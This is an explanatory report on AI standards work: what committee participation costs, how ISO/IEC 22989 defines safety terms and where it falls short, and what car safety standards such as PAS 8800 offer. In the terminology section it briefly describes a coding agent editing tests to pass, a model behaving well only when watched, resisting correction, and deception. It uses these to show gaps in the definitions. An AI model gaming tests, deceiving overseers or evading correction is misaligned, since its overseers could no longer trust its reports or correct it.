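These are individual impressions, and the speaker may have been exaggerating, since 80 hours a week is two full-time jobs. The gap is still very large at 40 hours. Someone who gives five hours a week takes 18 months to put in 390 hours, which a full-time standards employee works in under ten weeks. The employee may not feel comfortable by then, because some of the learning depends on sitting through ballots and comment rounds that come only a few times a year.

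AFNOR, the French standards body, gives a much lower figure. It tells prospective members that writing a standard takes one person one day a month for 18 months on average, or 18 working days. That may be realistic for a member who reads drafts and occasionally comments, but it leaves little time to write a test method and defend it against objections. The estimate also comes from a recruitment brochure, in which AFNOR tells companies that those active in standards have 20% more growth in turnover.

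ECOS's *Greater civil society and SME inclusion in international standardisation* (2025), a report for an EU forum on standards, explains that companies treat the hours they spend on standards work as an investment because the resulting standards help them sell products. Nonprofits such as consumer groups, unions and environmental organisations have no such sales to cover the cost, so they can take part only with dedicated funding.

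In a January 2026 talk to committee officers, included in CEN-CENELEC's *Annex III Organizations* (2026), ETUC called standardisation's business model "pay to play" and said that only "professional" standardisers can afford to participate. Before joining a committee, ETUC asks whether it can fund the work for several years. It has 3.6 full-time-equivalent staff overseeing standards and 14 to 17 experts on committees, covering subjects from AI to hairdressers' gloves. ETUC also said it doesn't have an expert to send to each of the 34 countries where CEN and CENELEC have members.

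### Why the work counts for little in a university career

University researchers who can get time for standards work still have to explain to hiring panels what they contributed. Drafts are confidential, so researchers can't show them to a panel or quote them in a paper, and the published standard normally won't credit them for the clauses they wrote.

Standards work can also outlast a research contract. Suppose a postdoctoral researcher started a three-year contract in May 2023, when the Commission requested the standard that became EN 18286. The contract would have ended in May 2026, two months before CEN and CENELEC adopted the text. The researcher would have applied for the next job with nothing public to show for the work, while colleagues who spent those years writing papers would have had several.

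There is little direct evidence on how hiring panels and grant reviewers judge standards work. A Dutch study of higher education by Forum Standaardisatie, which advises the government on open standards, found that teaching about standardisation almost always depends on one motivated lecturer and disappears when that person leaves. Even the strongest programmes reach at most a few hundred students a year, and no accreditation rule or government policy encourages universities to offer them. A department that treats standardisation as one lecturer's personal interest will probably treat committee work the same way.

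Roberts and Ziosi suggest crediting academic contributions to standards much as citations are credited. A researcher could then list a clause on a CV as evidence of impact. Standards bodies would have to record who contributed what and let contributors disclose it, which would be a big change for JTC 21, where even affiliations are confidential. Until then, it probably makes sense to publish the underlying method as a paper before taking it to a committee.

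### Grants, training and their effects

StandICT.eu, an EU-funded fellowship programme for digital standards, was the largest recent source of money for individual experts in Europe. In nine calls between May 2023 and June 2025, it received 961 applications and funded 342, for a total of €2,924,511, or about €8,550 each. AI was the most common subject, with 66 fellowships (19%), and academics received 99 of the 342 fellowships. Most fellowships lasted six months. Those funded in the first two calls included work on bias testing in JTC 21 and on record keeping for the AI Act.

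The budget was about the same as in the previous programme, but applications rose by 39%, so the acceptance rate fell from 48% to 36%.

StandICT.eu credits its fellows with 243 direct contributions to new standards and 47 new working groups, but these results are self-reported and have no comparison group. Of the funded fellows, 82 held posts such as chair or convenor, and many of them would presumably have contributed without the funding.

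The programme also brought in fewer new people than its size suggests. In the first call, 30% of fellows were new to StandICT.eu (Muscella, Marill and colleagues, 2023, *Following the Fellows*). In the second, only five of 37 were new (Muscella, Marill and colleagues, 2024, *Following the Fellows*). Repeat funding isn't necessarily a fault, since Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees asked for small, focused and continued grants for academics and people from the Global South, and said that few exist.

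The EU also funds stakeholder organisations such as ETUC and ANEC under Annex III of its standardisation regulation. They can join any CEN or CENELEC committee without applying, and can publish a formal opinion on a draft during a vote. ETUC says the opinion has "limited teeth" and rarely uses it. The organisations have no such rights at ISO and IEC. ECOS reports that some committees there have rejected liaison requests from ECOS, ETUC and SBS, and that others took so long to vote that the applicant risked missing a comment deadline. ANEC, the consumer organisation, asks for stable funding in *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation*, so it evidently doesn't regard the present support as secure.

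Foundations have paid for some of the AI work. ANEC's *Ongoing and past projects* describes a task force of nine consumer experts from eight countries, which the European AI & Society Fund financed in 2025. The experts met in Brussels for two days, received training on AI standards and then followed JTC 21's work. Another grant paid for a checklist for people commenting on drafts and a two-and-a-half-hour training session on fundamental rights. ANEC doesn't report whether either project changed a draft.

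Standards bodies offer courses, but Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees rarely mentioned them as a useful way to learn how the institutions work. Courses can explain the voting rules, but they probably help less with knowing whom to persuade before a meeting.

### When more people slow the committee down

Some of the same interviewees said that efforts to include more people had slowed the process. Many new participants couldn't attend consistently, so they joined discussions late and reopened topics on which the group had nearly reached consensus. Others didn't understand the procedure well enough to raise their points properly.

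Nobody has measured how much time this takes, and it can be time well spent. A group may have settled a point quickly because nobody affected by it was present. But the complaint matters for how funders should spend their money. A six-month grant ends a year before its holder is likely to feel comfortable taking part, so funders may well achieve more by giving one person six grants in a row than by giving six people one each.

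### A two-year budget

The following budget is illustrative. It covers one researcher at a German public university who spends half of each week on JTC 21.

| Item | Assumption | Cost over two years |
|---|---|---|
| Working time | Half of a post that costs €100,000 a year, including overheads | €100,000 |
| Travel | Eight four-day trips at €1,200 each | €9,600 |
| Published standards | Ten at €200 each | €2,000 |
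| Committee fee | University exemption | €0 |
| **Total** | | **€111,600** |

A full-time year has 1,600 working hours, so an hour costs €62.50. Each trip costs €300 for transport, €160 a night for four nights, and €65 a day for meals and local travel. The researcher attends two plenaries and two working group meetings a year in person and joins the rest online. Prices stay constant, and another grant pays for the research itself, including any study across several laboratories. A nonprofit with eight staff would pay another €800 for two years of DIN membership at the 2025 rate.

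Working time makes up 90% of the total cost. Waiving every fee would save this researcher nothing, and moving all meetings online would save less than 9%. An average StandICT.eu fellowship would pay for about 137 hours, or roughly five hours a week for six months. This matches the interviewee's figure for civil society.

If the researcher needs 18 months to become comfortable, only six months of the two years remain. A third year would raise the cost by about half, or €54,800, and triple the remaining time to 18 months. A funder who can afford two years therefore has good reason to consider paying for three.

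Commenting only at the public enquiry is far cheaper. Suppose the researcher spends 40 hours on each draft, including writing replacement wording, and buys two of the standards it refers to. That costs €2,900 per draft, or €11,600 for four drafts over two years, about a tenth of the half-time budget. The researcher doesn't travel and, under these assumptions, pays no fee. The researcher mainly has to watch the deadlines. In the Netherlands, for example, NEN set 11 May 2026 as the closing date for comments on the European draft about the accuracy of computer vision systems.

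Forty hours is probably enough for a researcher who has found a wrong formula or a loose definition, but is unlikely to be enough for one proposing a new test method, which someone usually has to defend in meetings.

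## How do terminology standards fix the meaning of AI safety concepts?

A loose definition is worth correcting because it can end up in many standards. SC 42 keeps its shared vocabulary in ISO/IEC 22989 (*Information technology*, 2022), which has more than 110 entries, according to Holistic AI's *ISO and IEC Make Foundational Standard on Artificial Intelligence Publicly Available*. Unlike most ISO standards, it is free to read. CEN and CENELEC adopted it as a European standard in 2023.

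A vocabulary places no duties on providers by itself, but when another standard lists it as a normative reference, its definitions apply in that standard as if the drafters had copied them out. Under the ISO/IEC Directives, committees should also look for an existing definition before writing a new one. For example, the group drafting SC 42's specification on controllability took its definition of that word from the draft of 22989. Committees can still use different definitions, and some have.

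### A definition that can replace its term

Under the ISO/IEC Directives, a definition must be able to replace its term in a sentence, so it begins without an article and ends without a full stop. It usually names a broader class and then states what distinguishes the concept from others in that class. ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI agent as an automated entity that perceives its surroundings, reacts to them and acts "to achieve its goals". "Automated" has its own entry, so a reader who is unsure of the word can replace it with its definition too.

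This definition of an agent is broad. A thermostat arguably qualifies, because it senses the temperature and acts to reach its setting, and so does a model that writes software for hours without supervision. "Autonomous" has a narrower meaning than in ordinary use, applying only to a system that can change its own goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. The model that writes software may therefore be automated but not autonomous, however long it works alone.

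ISO/IEC 22989 defines an AI system as generating outputs for "human-defined objectives" and an agent as acting to achieve "its goals". It does not specify whether these goals are the same as the human-defined objectives, and it has no term for the case in which they differ, a gap that matters to safety researchers.

### Where researchers mean something else

The wording below comes from a table that experts compiled to compare terms across ISO/IEC documents, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42/WG 3's *What is Trustworthiness characteristics matrix?*

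| Term | Definition in ISO/IEC 22989 | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | "ability of a system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances" | Which measure of performance counts |
| Reliability | "property of consistent intended behaviour and results" | How consistent, and who decides what was intended |
| Controllability | Property that "allows a human or another external agent to intervene" in the system's functioning | Whether the system might work against the intervention |
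| Transparency (of a system) | Property that "appropriate information about the system is made available to relevant stakeholders" | Whether anyone understands how the model works inside |
| Explainability | Property of expressing "important factors influencing the AI system results" in a way people can understand | How to tell a true explanation from a plausible one |

Researchers often use "robustness" more broadly than ISO/IEC 22989 does. The glossary entry *Robustness* covers hostile attacks and "skewed goal-execution by an automated learner", which means a system has learned to pursue the wrong thing. Such a system could count as robust under the standard. For example, a provider might measure a coding agent by the share of software tests its code passes. If the agent has learned to edit the tests and its pass rate stays at 100% in every project, it maintains its performance by that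 measure.

The definition of controllability seems to require little more than a working off switch. Safety researchers also want to know whether a system is corrigible, meaning that it would accept correction rather than try to avoid it. The definition also allows control by "another external agent", which could be a second AI system, so a provider could call a system controllable even if no human could intervene in time.

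The definition of explainability requires the system itself to express the factors that actually influence its result, so a fluent but false explanation doesn't qualify. Read literally, it also means that a model doesn't become explainable when researchers build a separate tool to trace its internal workings.

### Putting "robustness" into a requirement

A committee might write this clause for the chest X-ray system in the earlier example:

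> The provider shall demonstrate the robustness of the system.

With the definition in place of the term, it becomes:

> The provider shall demonstrate the ability of the system to maintain its level of performance under any circumstances.

"Performance" is also defined, as "measurable result". If the reader substitutes that definition too, the provider has to maintain the system's "level of measurable result", which doesn't specify which result. The provider could choose the share of sick patients the system finds, the share of healthy patients it clears, or the time it takes per image.

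Nobody could show compliance with "any circumstances" either, because no finite number of tests could rule out a failure. Even 30,000 trials without a failure would put an upper limit on the failure rate only for the kind of images the tester sampled. SC 42 did intend the phrase to be broad. An earlier report on neural networks uses the same definition, with a note that it should not exclude hardware failure. Taken literally, the definition would require the hospital's system to keep finding disease after its server had broken down.

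A more generous reading is that "any circumstances" means whichever circumstances the standard goes on to list. The committee then has to write the list, and might end up with this:

> The system shall find at least 90% of the cases in the image set in Annex B at each noise level given there.

An assessor can check this clause, but its drafters had to specify the measure, the level and the conditions themselves. The clause no longer uses the word "robustness" and doesn't need it.

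Documents about measuring robustness use narrower wording. The ISO/IEC (2023) standard on formal methods for neural networks refers to "varying conditions", and ISO/IEC's draft on statistical methods refers to "locally varying conditions". An older definition for software, which SEBoK's *Robustness (glossary)* reproduces, refers to "invalid inputs or stressful environmental conditions".

The quality standard ISO/IEC 25059 changes a different part of the definition of robustness, replacing "performance" with "functional correctness". According to the software architecture site arc42, this is because software engineers usually take performance to mean speed and efficiency. ISO/IEC 25059 also treats robustness as a part of reliability, whereas ISO/IEC 22989 defines the two separately. A committee that requires "robustness" therefore needs to state which standard's definition it is using.

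### Settling a dispute without arguing it

ISO/IEC 22989 applies the term "artificial general intelligence" to any AI system that handles many kinds of task "with a satisfactory level of performance". Chatbots arguably met that definition some time ago, though people still disagree about whether artificial general intelligence exists. A note in the standard adds that many people use the term for systems that can do every task a human can, but the note doesn't change the definition.

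Definitions of bias have more practical consequences. ISO/IEC TR 24027, a 2021 technical report on bias in AI systems, defines it as a "systematic difference in treatment of certain objects, people, or groups in comparison to others", where treatment includes predictions and decisions. A year earlier, an ISO/IEC report on testing AI had instead defined bias as the distance between a model's prediction and "a desired fair prediction", which makes it a kind of error, close to inaccuracy.

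Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups, and 900 people in the first group and 800 in the second would repay. A system that makes no errors approves exactly those 1,700 people, which is 90% of the first group and 80% of the second. Under TR 24027, this difference in approval rates is bias. Under the testing report, whether the system is biased depends on what the tester considers fair. If the fair prediction is whether the person will repay, the distance between the system's predictions and the fair ones is zero, so the system has no bias.

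The two definitions give opposite results for the same system, and neither includes an argument about what lenders owe applicants. SC 42 chose the definition based on differences between groups when it wrote 22989, which copies the entry from TR 24027 with one recorded change, the removal of a comma.

Under the broad definition, a system that refers older patients for extra checks is also biased, and few people would want to forbid that. Drafters therefore write about "unwanted" bias, which shifts the dispute to who decides what is unwanted. According to ETUC, JTC 21's draft on bias includes bias that the provider and deployer do not want "according to their specification" of the system. That phrase leaves out the people the system assesses, although the draft applies it in the context of the AI Act, which protects them.

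The copying also shows that researchers can influence a standard through a technical report, which is easier to get approved. This report's definition appeared in an international standard within a year. A safety group that cannot yet get a requirement accepted might still get a good definition into a report.

### What the generative AI amendment adds

ISO and IEC published 22989 in July 2022, four months before ChatGPT's release, and it has no entry for "large language model". The draft amendment, ISO/IEC (2025), adds that term and 16 other entries, including "foundation model", "prompt" and "token". The new entries describe types of models and their components, and none is in the part of the vocabulary on trustworthiness.

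In a clause on societal impact, the amendment describes alignment as "the endeavour of ensuring that AI system use and outcomes are aligned" with human values and expectations. This description is circular, and an endeavour is hard to measure. It also refers to outcomes but not to the system's own goals, so a model that behaves well only when it predicts that people are watching could count as aligned until it misbehaves.

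| Term | Status in 22989 and its draft amendment |
|---|---|
| Agent | Defined in 2022; SC 42 plans further terms for agentic AI |
| Alignment | Described in the amendment, but not among the definitions |
| Hallucination | Mentioned in the amendment, but not among the definitions |
| Deception | No definition |
| Reward hacking | No definition |

Other committees may define these words in their own documents. According to ETUC, for example, the drafts of prEN 18229-1 and prEN 18229-2 both included terminology in their scope in late 2025. The drafts are confidential, so outsiders cannot easily compare them. The committee has asked a group to look for missing and inconsistent terms across its projects.

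Where no definition exists, a researcher who proposes a test has to propose a definition too. This looks feasible for reward hacking, which could be defined as behaviour that raises a measured reward without achieving the objective the reward was meant to represent. If a standard required providers to report every such case they observed, an assessor could check compliance by comparing the system's logs with the written objective.

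Deception is much harder to define. If the definition requires intent, an assessor has to establish what the model intended, and without that requirement, every mistake that misleads a user counts. A committee could limit the term to statements that contradict the model's recorded reasoning, which an assessor can check, but this definition would miss models that deceive without recording their reasoning.

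### Define early, or wait?

The introduction to ISO/IEC 22989 argues for defining terms early, because shared concepts let people compare AI products on properties such as robustness and accuracy, and help a wider audience understand the technology. A buyer comparing two test reports does need shared definitions, since one laboratory might otherwise use "robustness" to mean resistance to noise and another to mean resistance to hostile inputs. Shared terms also make it easier to read a law together with its standards. But ISO/IEC 22989 defines robustness so broadly that both laboratories could cite the definition correctly and still report results that nobody can compare.

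The term "risk" shows the danger of settling on a definition too soon or borrowing one. For ISO/IEC 22989, SC 42 took "effect of uncertainty on objectives" from a general ISO standard on risk management, with a note that the effect can be positive. The AI Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, so a possible gain can count as a risk in ISO/IEC 22989 but not under the Act. A standard written to support the Act therefore can't reuse SC 42's definition unchanged.

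A draft can misdefine even a simple technical term. The draft amendment defines a token as a "unit of content that an AI model treats as semantically meaningful". Many researchers would probably object, because language models often split words into fragments that mean nothing alone. An expert could correct the definition with a short comment.

Defining a term early seems safest when it refers to something a tester can point to, such as a prompt or an edited test file. It is riskier when the term refers to a property that researchers still measure in conflicting ways. A technical report can record a provisional definition of such a term, and a standard can omit the term and specify the test.

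Correcting a standard takes a long time. ISO reviews each international standard at least every five years, after which its members can confirm, revise or withdraw it. In July 2026, BSI listed ISO/IEC 22989 as current but under review. A committee can also amend part of a standard between reviews, as SC 42 is doing for generative AI. ISO/IEC registered that project in October 2023. National bodies approved the draft with comments in the enquiry vote that closed in November 2025, but ISO/IEC still listed it as a draft in May 2026. The catalogue entry for the European version, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), gives a publication date of 17 March 2027. That would be almost 41 months after registration, about as long as EN 18286 took from request to citation.

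A revised definition doesn't apply to every standard that uses the old one. The Bureau of Indian Standards explains in its adoption of another ISO/IEC standard that a reference with a year points only to that edition, while a reference without one points to the latest edition, including any amendments. Changing the definition of "robustness" in ISO/IEC 22989 could therefore immediately alter a provider's obligations under one standard but not under another.

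The next opportunity to change the vocabulary is the planned second amendment to ISO/IEC 22989, on agentic AI. ISO/IEC registered the project on 26 October 2025, and DIN lists a parallel project in JTC 21 that began that December. SC 42 is also amending its framework for machine learning systems to cover agents, and in June 2026 ISO/IEC still listed that companion project as not yet at committee ballot. If the second amendment to 22989 takes as long as the first, SC 42's new terms for agents will appear in early 2029.

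## What does car safety show about writing standards for machine learning?

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, uses SC 42's vocabulary for AI only where it doesn't clash with existing car safety terms. Car engineers, for example, have long used "controllability" to mean how easily the people involved can avoid harm once something goes wrong, while SC 42 uses it to mean the ability to intervene in a system. ISO/PAS 8800 is the latest of three car safety documents, and each of the later two covers a kind of failure that the previous one didn't.

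### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262, first published in 2011, covers *functional safety*, which concerns hazards caused by faults in a car's electronics and software. A memory chip might fail at random, or a programmer might make a mistake that affects every car of that model. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in the relevant situation and how easily people could avoid the harm. These ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. Higher levels require stricter design and testing.

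A car can also be dangerous when every part works as designed. A radar might mistake a steel bridge for an obstacle and make the car brake hard on a motorway. ISO 21448 covers such hazards under the name *safety of the intended functionality*, or SOTIF. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (2023) explains that these hazards come from *functional insufficiencies*, which means that either the engineers specified the wrong behaviour or some part of the car doesn't perform well enough. An insufficiency stays harmless until a *triggering condition*, such as glare or heavy spray, activates it.

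ISO 26262 largely assumes that engineers can write down what the software should do and then check the code against that description. Nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian looks like, so developers train a machine learning model on thousands of images instead. SOTIF does cover weak perception, but Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, agree with earlier critics that neither standard deals adequately with AI. They think safety work should focus much more on the data.

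PAS 8800 adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions in AI components and extends SOTIF to their insufficiencies. It also covers some AI that SOTIF does not, because SOTIF applies only where safety depends on awareness of the car's surroundings. ISO's example is an engine control unit that uses AI to improve its performance. Similarly, *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO 26262 and PAS 8800, but not SOTIF, to a model that estimates a battery's charge.

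### Finding the dangerous situations

SOTIF sorts driving situations by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car behaves hazardously in them.

| | Hazardous | Not hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | Area 2 | Area 1 |
| **Unknown** | Area 3 | Area 4 |

The developer tries to shrink areas 2 and 3. For a known hazard, engineers identify the triggering condition and change the car. They might fit a better sensor, lower the speed, or remove the situation from the *operational design domain*, the set of roads, speeds and weather in which the system may drive. Then they test the change, and if the car now handles the situation safely, the situation moves to area 1.

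Developers search for unknown hazards with long test drives, simulations that vary conditions at random, tests that combine conditions already known to be difficult, and reports from cars in use. Each discovery moves a situation from area 3 (unknown hazards) to area 2 (known hazards), so a growing list of known hazards can be a sign of progress. No search can prove that area 3 is empty, so developers have to argue from test results that the remaining risk is below a limit chosen in advance.

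### What PAS 8800 requires

Under PAS 8800, developers start from the safety requirements that vehicle engineers assign to the AI component. They refine these using the inputs the component will receive, safety analyses and any insufficiencies that appear in operation, according to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026). They set requirements for the datasets, build the model and verify it. An assurance argument connects the evidence to the claim that the component is safe enough. Developers monitor the component after release and may return to any earlier stage based on what they find.

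*Overview of Emerging Safety Standards* (Ramesh, 2024), a General Motors presentation, quotes two clauses from a draft. One requires developers to define a life cycle for their datasets, from requirements to maintenance. The other requires an assurance argument that the AI system "fulfils its safety requirements". Both are process requirements, and neither contains a number.

ISO explains in the introduction to PAS 8800 that uses of AI vary so widely, and the field changes so fast, that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptable level of risk. PAS 8800 applies only to the car industry, which had by then worked with a functional safety standard for 13 years, but it still leaves each project to set its own limits. This casts some doubt on the idea that sectoral standards will supply the thresholds that horizontal ones can't.

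PAS 8800 also leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle level. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) objects that the standard therefore assumes someone has already turned whole-vehicle risk into measurable targets for the AI component. Existing standards don't supply those targets for cars that drive themselves but can ask a human to take over, so a developer could follow PAS 8800 carefully and verify that the component meets an error rate nobody had justified.

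### A pedestrian detector in low sun

In an invented example, a driverless car drives in a city at up to 50 km/h and uses a camera and a radar to detect pedestrians. Its engineers notice that the camera's neural network sometimes misses people crossing the road when the sun is low and straight ahead. No part is faulty, so this is a SOTIF hazard. Low sun is the triggering condition, and the situation is in area 2.

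At 50 km/h the car travels 13.9 metres a second. If it takes half a second to react and then slows by 7 metres per second every second, it needs about 21 metres to stop. The engineers require detection at 30 metres, which leaves two-thirds of a second to spare. They also allow the car to miss at most 1 in 100,000 pedestrians who cross in low sun. The radar misses about 1 in 100. If the radar and camera fail independently, the camera may miss at most 1 in 1,000.

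Splitting the target between the sensors greatly reduces the number of test crossings needed. By the 3/*n* rule, showing that the whole car meets its limit would take 300,000 crossings without a miss. Testing the sensors separately takes 3,000 for the camera and 300 for the radar. But those 3,300 crossings can't establish that the sensors fail independently. A child stepping out from behind a parked van, for example, might be hard for both to detect. If the radar misses 1 in 10 of the people the camera misses, the car misses 1 in 10,000 overall, ten times the limit.

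The engineers then examine their data and find that only 400 of 200,000 pedestrian images show the sun ahead and less than 10 degrees above the horizon. They write a dataset requirement that sets a minimum number of low-sun crossings for each combination of sun height, wet or dry road, and adult or child. The crossings must come from at least 20 streets, and no street may appear in both the training and the test data.

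The labels have to come from a laser sensor as well as from people, because human labellers see the same washed-out image that the network receives. If they also overlook the pedestrian, the test will count the network's miss as correct.

For the test, the engineers collect 3,000 separate crossings, counting each one once however many video frames it produces. One car recording ten suitable crossings a day would need 300 days. Simulation is much quicker, but it helps only if simulated glare affects the network the way real glare does.

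The camera misses 21 of the 3,000 pedestrians, seven times its limit. The engineers add training data, fit a camera that handles strong contrast better, and limit the car to 30 km/h when the sun is low and ahead. At that speed it can stop in about 9 metres, so a late detection is less dangerous. Because they have tuned the system to the old crossings, they repeat the test with 3,000 new ones and find no misses.

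The *assurance case* gives the reasons to believe the car is now safe enough. Its main claim is that the risk from failing to detect pedestrians in low sun is acceptable within the operational design domain, and five other claims support it.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The limit of 1 in 100,000 is strict enough | Hazard analysis for the whole vehicle | Low-sun crossings are more common than the analysis assumed |
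| The data resemble real low-sun crossings | Comparison with streets and sun angles in the city | The service expands to another city |
| The camera misses at most 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 new crossings without a miss | Engineers retrain the network |
| The camera and radar rarely miss the same person | Tests of situations that are hard for both | A situation that nobody thought to test |
| Monitoring will reveal if the camera gets worse | Logs of disagreements between the sensors | Both sensors miss the same person |

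An assessor would do well to start with the fourth claim, because it saved the most testing and has the weakest evidence.

Once the cars are in service, they log every low-sun crossing in which the radar detects a person and the camera doesn't. With 4,000 low-sun crossings a month, a camera that meets its limit should produce at most about four entries. Twelve would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 months, so the engineers would have to reopen the case. The logs don't include pedestrians whom both sensors missed.

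### How the research got in

Academics had identified much of the problem years before ISO's committee took it up. Salay and Czarnecki (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, examined where the standard doesn't fit machine learning and recommended changes in five areas. Their follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), went through the software part of ISO 26262 requirement by requirement, adapted each one and proposed additions where it found gaps. PAS 8800 also includes a gap analysis of ISO 26262 for machine learning, in an annex. The resemblance doesn't prove the committee borrowed from them, since anyone adapting the standard would have to do a similar analysis.

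Research and the standard are more closely linked for perception failures. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) traces a wrong output to an insufficiency in the model that particular inputs expose, which extends SOTIF's idea of triggering conditions to neural networks. PAS 8800 also has a causal model, which developers use to derive safety requirements. Simon Burton, who wrote the 2022 paper, also led the ISO working group that drafted PAS 8800.

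For safety arguments, the most relevant academic work is probably AMLAS, a method that Richard Hawkins and colleagues developed at the University of York. Engineers using it produce evidence at each stage of machine learning and fit it into argument templates. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) discusses it alongside PAS 8800, whose assurance argument likewise runs through the whole life cycle. But engineers have to fill in AMLAS's templates by hand, and *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) warns that this may not scale to large systems with several learned components.

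From the beginning, the committee planned the document as a publicly available specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. The original proposal, BSI's *Road Vehicles -- Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives no reason for this choice, but it is easy to understand given the unsettled science. SOTIF also started as a specification in 2019 and became a full standard in 2022.

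Even the lighter form took more than three years. ISO presented the project to UN vehicle regulators in September 2021 (ISO, 2021). The schedule in Ramesh's slides put the approval ballot in January and February 2024, but ISO held it from August to October that year and published the document in December.

ISO marked PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026 and is splitting it into a series of full standards. It registered the first, *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on 7 October. Part 1 contains only definitions and concepts, and on the 36-month track it would appear in October 2029. The general requirements are in Part 2, which was still a proposal in March.

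Researchers may find it easier to contribute to two technical reports that the same working group began in June 2026, DIN's *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. A new way to measure how glare affects a detector would fit the second.

### Philip Koopman and UL 4600

Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, was the main author of UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. Koopman drafted it with colleagues at Edge Case Research, a company Koopman had co-founded. A panel of companies, academics, insurers and government agencies reviewed the text and voted on it before UL, a US safety organisation, published it in April 2020. Koopman started with a nearly complete draft, whereas a researcher in an ISO working group usually argues for one clause at a time.

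UL 4600 requires the developer to write a safety case and have someone independent assess it. It sets no minimum performance and prescribes no technology. Much of the text lists hazards and common mistakes, and the developer must address each one in the case or explain why it doesn't apply.

This structure suits research that hasn't yet produced an agreed test. Someone who discovers that detectors fail in low sun can get that failure onto the list without first proving that 1 in 1,000 is the right limit. But the result depends heavily on the assessor, who has to recognise a weak argument without a pass mark.

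### 102 standards in progress

In a 2024 survey, Ullrich and colleagues counted 102 standards in progress on AI safety in automated driving. About a quarter came from SC 42 and another 17% from ISO's committee on intelligent transport systems. They counted broadly, including a revision of ISO 3888-2, which describes a test track for swerving around an obstacle and applies even to cars without AI.

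At least four of the 102 have appeared since, including PAS 8800. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, covers the design and testing of automated driving systems, and an annex applies PAS 8800 to them. SC 42 also published its specification on explainability and ISO/IEC 42005, a standard on assessing the impact of AI systems.

Ullrich and colleagues found that car standards paid much less attention to data than general AI standards did, though PAS 8800 has narrowed that gap. They also point out that fine-tuning a model changes its behaviour and invalidates earlier tests. A carmaker that adapts a pre-trained vision model therefore can't rely on its supplier's test results and has to test the finished detector.

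### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

Waymo runs driverless taxis in 15 US metropolitan areas, inside operating domains with mapped boundaries. In April 2026, six of its cars near Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones of a lane closure, according to The Washington Times (2026). CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* reports that Waymo paused freeway rides and recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles.

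NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, gives two possible causes: the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, or they gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Neither involves a broken part. The first is a perception error like the one in the low-sun example. The second looks more like a planning problem, which a better detector wouldn't solve.

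Waymo resumed freeway service later in the year. On 5 November, three of its cars entered an active closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and the next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. Waymo then paused freeway rides in all five markets that had them (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*). *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes two further recalls, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, which covered all 4,488 driverless vehicles.

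Any developer would list construction zones as a hazard, so the April entries presumably involved layouts or traffic that Waymo hadn't tested. The November entries are harder to excuse as unknown because, as the DMV's spokesperson pointed out in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, they followed restrictions and corrective measures from May. In SOTIF's terms, the hazard had moved from area 3 to area 2 and stayed there. "Construction zone" covers many situations, and a fix that works in the ones a company has tested may fail in others.

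The 13 entries in April and May happened on only three days. The cars run the same software, so when one misreads a closure, the cars behind it will probably do the same. Statistically, the 13 entries may amount to three or four independent failures, but a shared error still exposes road workers to several cars driving through the same closure.

Waymo calculates that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and nobody was hurt on Route 101, so the company would have passed a standard that measured only injury crashes. The DMV, however, judged its freeway driving an "imminent hazard". Both assessments can be correct, because a low average can hide a serious weakness in one situation. The DMV wants Waymo to show that its cars reliably detect construction zones and emergency vehicles before they return.

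### How much carries over to general-purpose models

A robotaxi company can draw its operating domain on a map and ask a regulator to approve it, as Waymo did for an expanded area of northern California in November 2025. Users of a general-purpose model, however, can ask it for almost anything in any language. The model's developer could still sort situations into SOTIF's four areas, but area 3 (unknown hazardous situations) would be enormous, and nobody could say what share of it a test had sampled.

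Carmakers can also use physics to set requirements. In the low-sun example, the car's speed and braking strength determined how early the detector had to work. No similar calculation gives an acceptable rate for a chatbot misleading people about their medication, let alone for helping someone plan an attack.

Car crashes leave evidence, and decades of records on human drivers provide a baseline. California also collects data from driverless car companies, and the rules in California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* let officials order the cars out of an emergency area. By contrast, harm from a language model often happens in private, and the user may never connect it to the model.

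In Europe an authority has to approve each type of vehicle before sale, whereas US manufacturers certify their own cars, although California requires permits for driverless ones. This approval is a limited advantage, because the authorities "lack a frame of reference" for auditing how companies develop AI, according to a proposal to UN regulators in GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*. PAS 8800 could supply one, but following it can't bring a presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Act leaves the requirements for type-approved cars largely to vehicle law.

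The car methods should transfer best to AI with a fixed purpose, such as the chest X-ray system or a tool that screens job applications. The provider of such a system can describe its inputs, list the conditions that cause errors and watch for those conditions in use.

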